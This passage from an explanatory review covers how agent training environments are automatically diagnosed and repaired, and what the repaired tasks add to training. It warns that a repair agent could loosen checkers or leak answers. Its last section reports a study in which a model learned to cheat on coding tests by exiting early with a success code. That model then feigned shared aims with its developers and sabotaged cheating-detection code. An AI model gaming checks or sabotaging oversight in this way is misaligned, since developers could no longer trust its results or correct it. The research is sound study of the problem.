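Suppose the solver overlooks the approval rule and pays invoice B in all eight attempts at the invoice task. The task is sound and the solver is at fault. A diagnosis agent that blames the task could make three bad repairs. It could delete the condition that B must stay unpaid, which loosens a correct checker. It could add "do not pay invoice B" to the request, which leaks the answer. Or it could remove invoice B from the data, which removes the task's difficulty.

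Any of these repairs would probably let the solver pass and raise the solvable share, so a higher share doesn't show that the repairs were good. The match rate in a question-answering loop has the same limitation. LegoEnv could have reported a solvable share close to 100% by loosening the checker in every unsolved environment.

Jiang and colleagues give their diagnosis agent detailed rules to prevent this. The agent must not weaken a task just because a solver made a mistake. It must change only the smallest broken part, list every condition it removes or relaxes, and check a failed attempt before using it as the new reference solution. The rules also cover the opposite error, in which the agent trusts a faulty task because the reference solution works, even though that solution may contain facts that no solver could find. These rules come from a later version of the instructions than the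 one used for the 997 repairs.

In a separate trial, a diagnosis agent with the later instructions worked on 100 unsolved environments. It produced 68 repairs that passed the automatic checker tests, but a further review rejected 17 of them, or a quarter. The solver then succeeded in 44 of the remaining 51. Jiang and colleagues do not report why the 17 repairs were rejected, or how many of the 997 repairs weakened a sound task.

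*WorkFactory* offers indirect evidence that its repairs did not remove the work its tasks require. After repair, the probe's attempts took about 1% more turns and 4% more tokens on average. If the refiner had often supplied the answers, the attempts should have become shorter. But length is a crude measure of difficulty, and a repaired task may take longer because the probe no longer gets stuck.

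Li and colleagues avoid part of the problem by leaving the solver out of the repair step. Their system repairs a task only when the task's reference solution fails in a fresh workspace. It uses the error logs to make repairs, may edit only approved files, and discards the task if it still fails after a limited number of tries. This prevents a solver's mistakes from causing the system to weaken a task, but it also means the system can't use a solver's failures to find hidden requirements.

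This makes their results on difficulty harder to interpret. The system starts with 639 tasks and lengthens them over 15 rounds, building each round on the tasks accepted in the one before. One early task asks the agent to compare two pairs of data files and save the results in three formats. By round 15, the task also requires the agent to repair the configuration and the data, and the reference solution has grown from 10 lines to 347. Across all tasks, the share that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved at least once in four attempts fell from 90% in the first round to 2.5% in the last.

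Li and colleagues attribute the fall to genuine difficulty, and the longer solutions support this explanation. But three-quarters of LegoEnv's unsolved environments were faulty, even though each had a working reference solution. Some of the late-round tasks may have similar faults, and the solver's failures alone are not enough to tell how many.

### What repaired tasks add to training

LegoEnv's data was useful overall. Training on successful attempts from its second round raised Qwen3.6-27B's score on AutomationBench, an outside test with 600 office tasks, from 16.0% to 32.0%. The third round added the repaired environments, and the score rose to 34.8%. But a second model stayed at 26.3%, and Qwen3.6-27B did worse on two other tests of tool use, falling from 68.5% to 59.1% and from 72.4% to 67.9%. Qwen3.6-27B's third-round scores are imprecise because they come from single evaluations,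 but they do not show a general benefit from the repairs.

Reinforcement learning gives better evidence that the repaired environments are usable. The share of attempts that passed rose from 40% to 52% in 316 repaired environments, and from 48% to 56% in 980 that had not needed repair. The training set also included 220 repaired environments that the solver had never solved in eight attempts. During training, the solver solved 48 of them at least once, so eight failures do not prove that a task is impossible.

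Zhang and colleagues found a clearer effect with their small web agent. On WebShop, an outside online shopping test, the agent scored 29.6% after training on unrepaired sites and 43.8% after training on repaired ones. However, the training on repaired sites also used a more detailed reward that gave credit for partial progress. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, training on repaired sites gave 37.2%, so the more detailed reward accounts for nearly half of the gain. The benefit of repair may be larger here because more than half of the original tasks had no working path.

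### When a checker rewards cheating

Most of LegoEnv's faulty checkers were too strict and rejected correct work. When a checker is too lenient, an agent can learn to exploit it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because their graders were vulnerable to these tricks. One trick was to end the test program early with the exit code that signals success.

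When the model learned to cheat on tests, its behaviour also worsened in unrelated situations. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. After safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation, but problems remained when it worked as an agent.

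One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the bad behaviour largely stopped spreading to other situations, probably because the model no longer learned from its cheating that it was the kind of system that misbehaves.

This experiment was close to a worst case, since the researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks where those tricks worked. A checker that accidentally omits one condition may only let careless work through, and the study does not show that a few such checkers in a large generated set would have the same effect. It does give reason to treat loosening a checker as a more serious mistake than wasting a few attempts on an impossible task. A developer would have to examine successful attempts to find an exploited checker, and LegoEnv's diagnosis agent never reads those.
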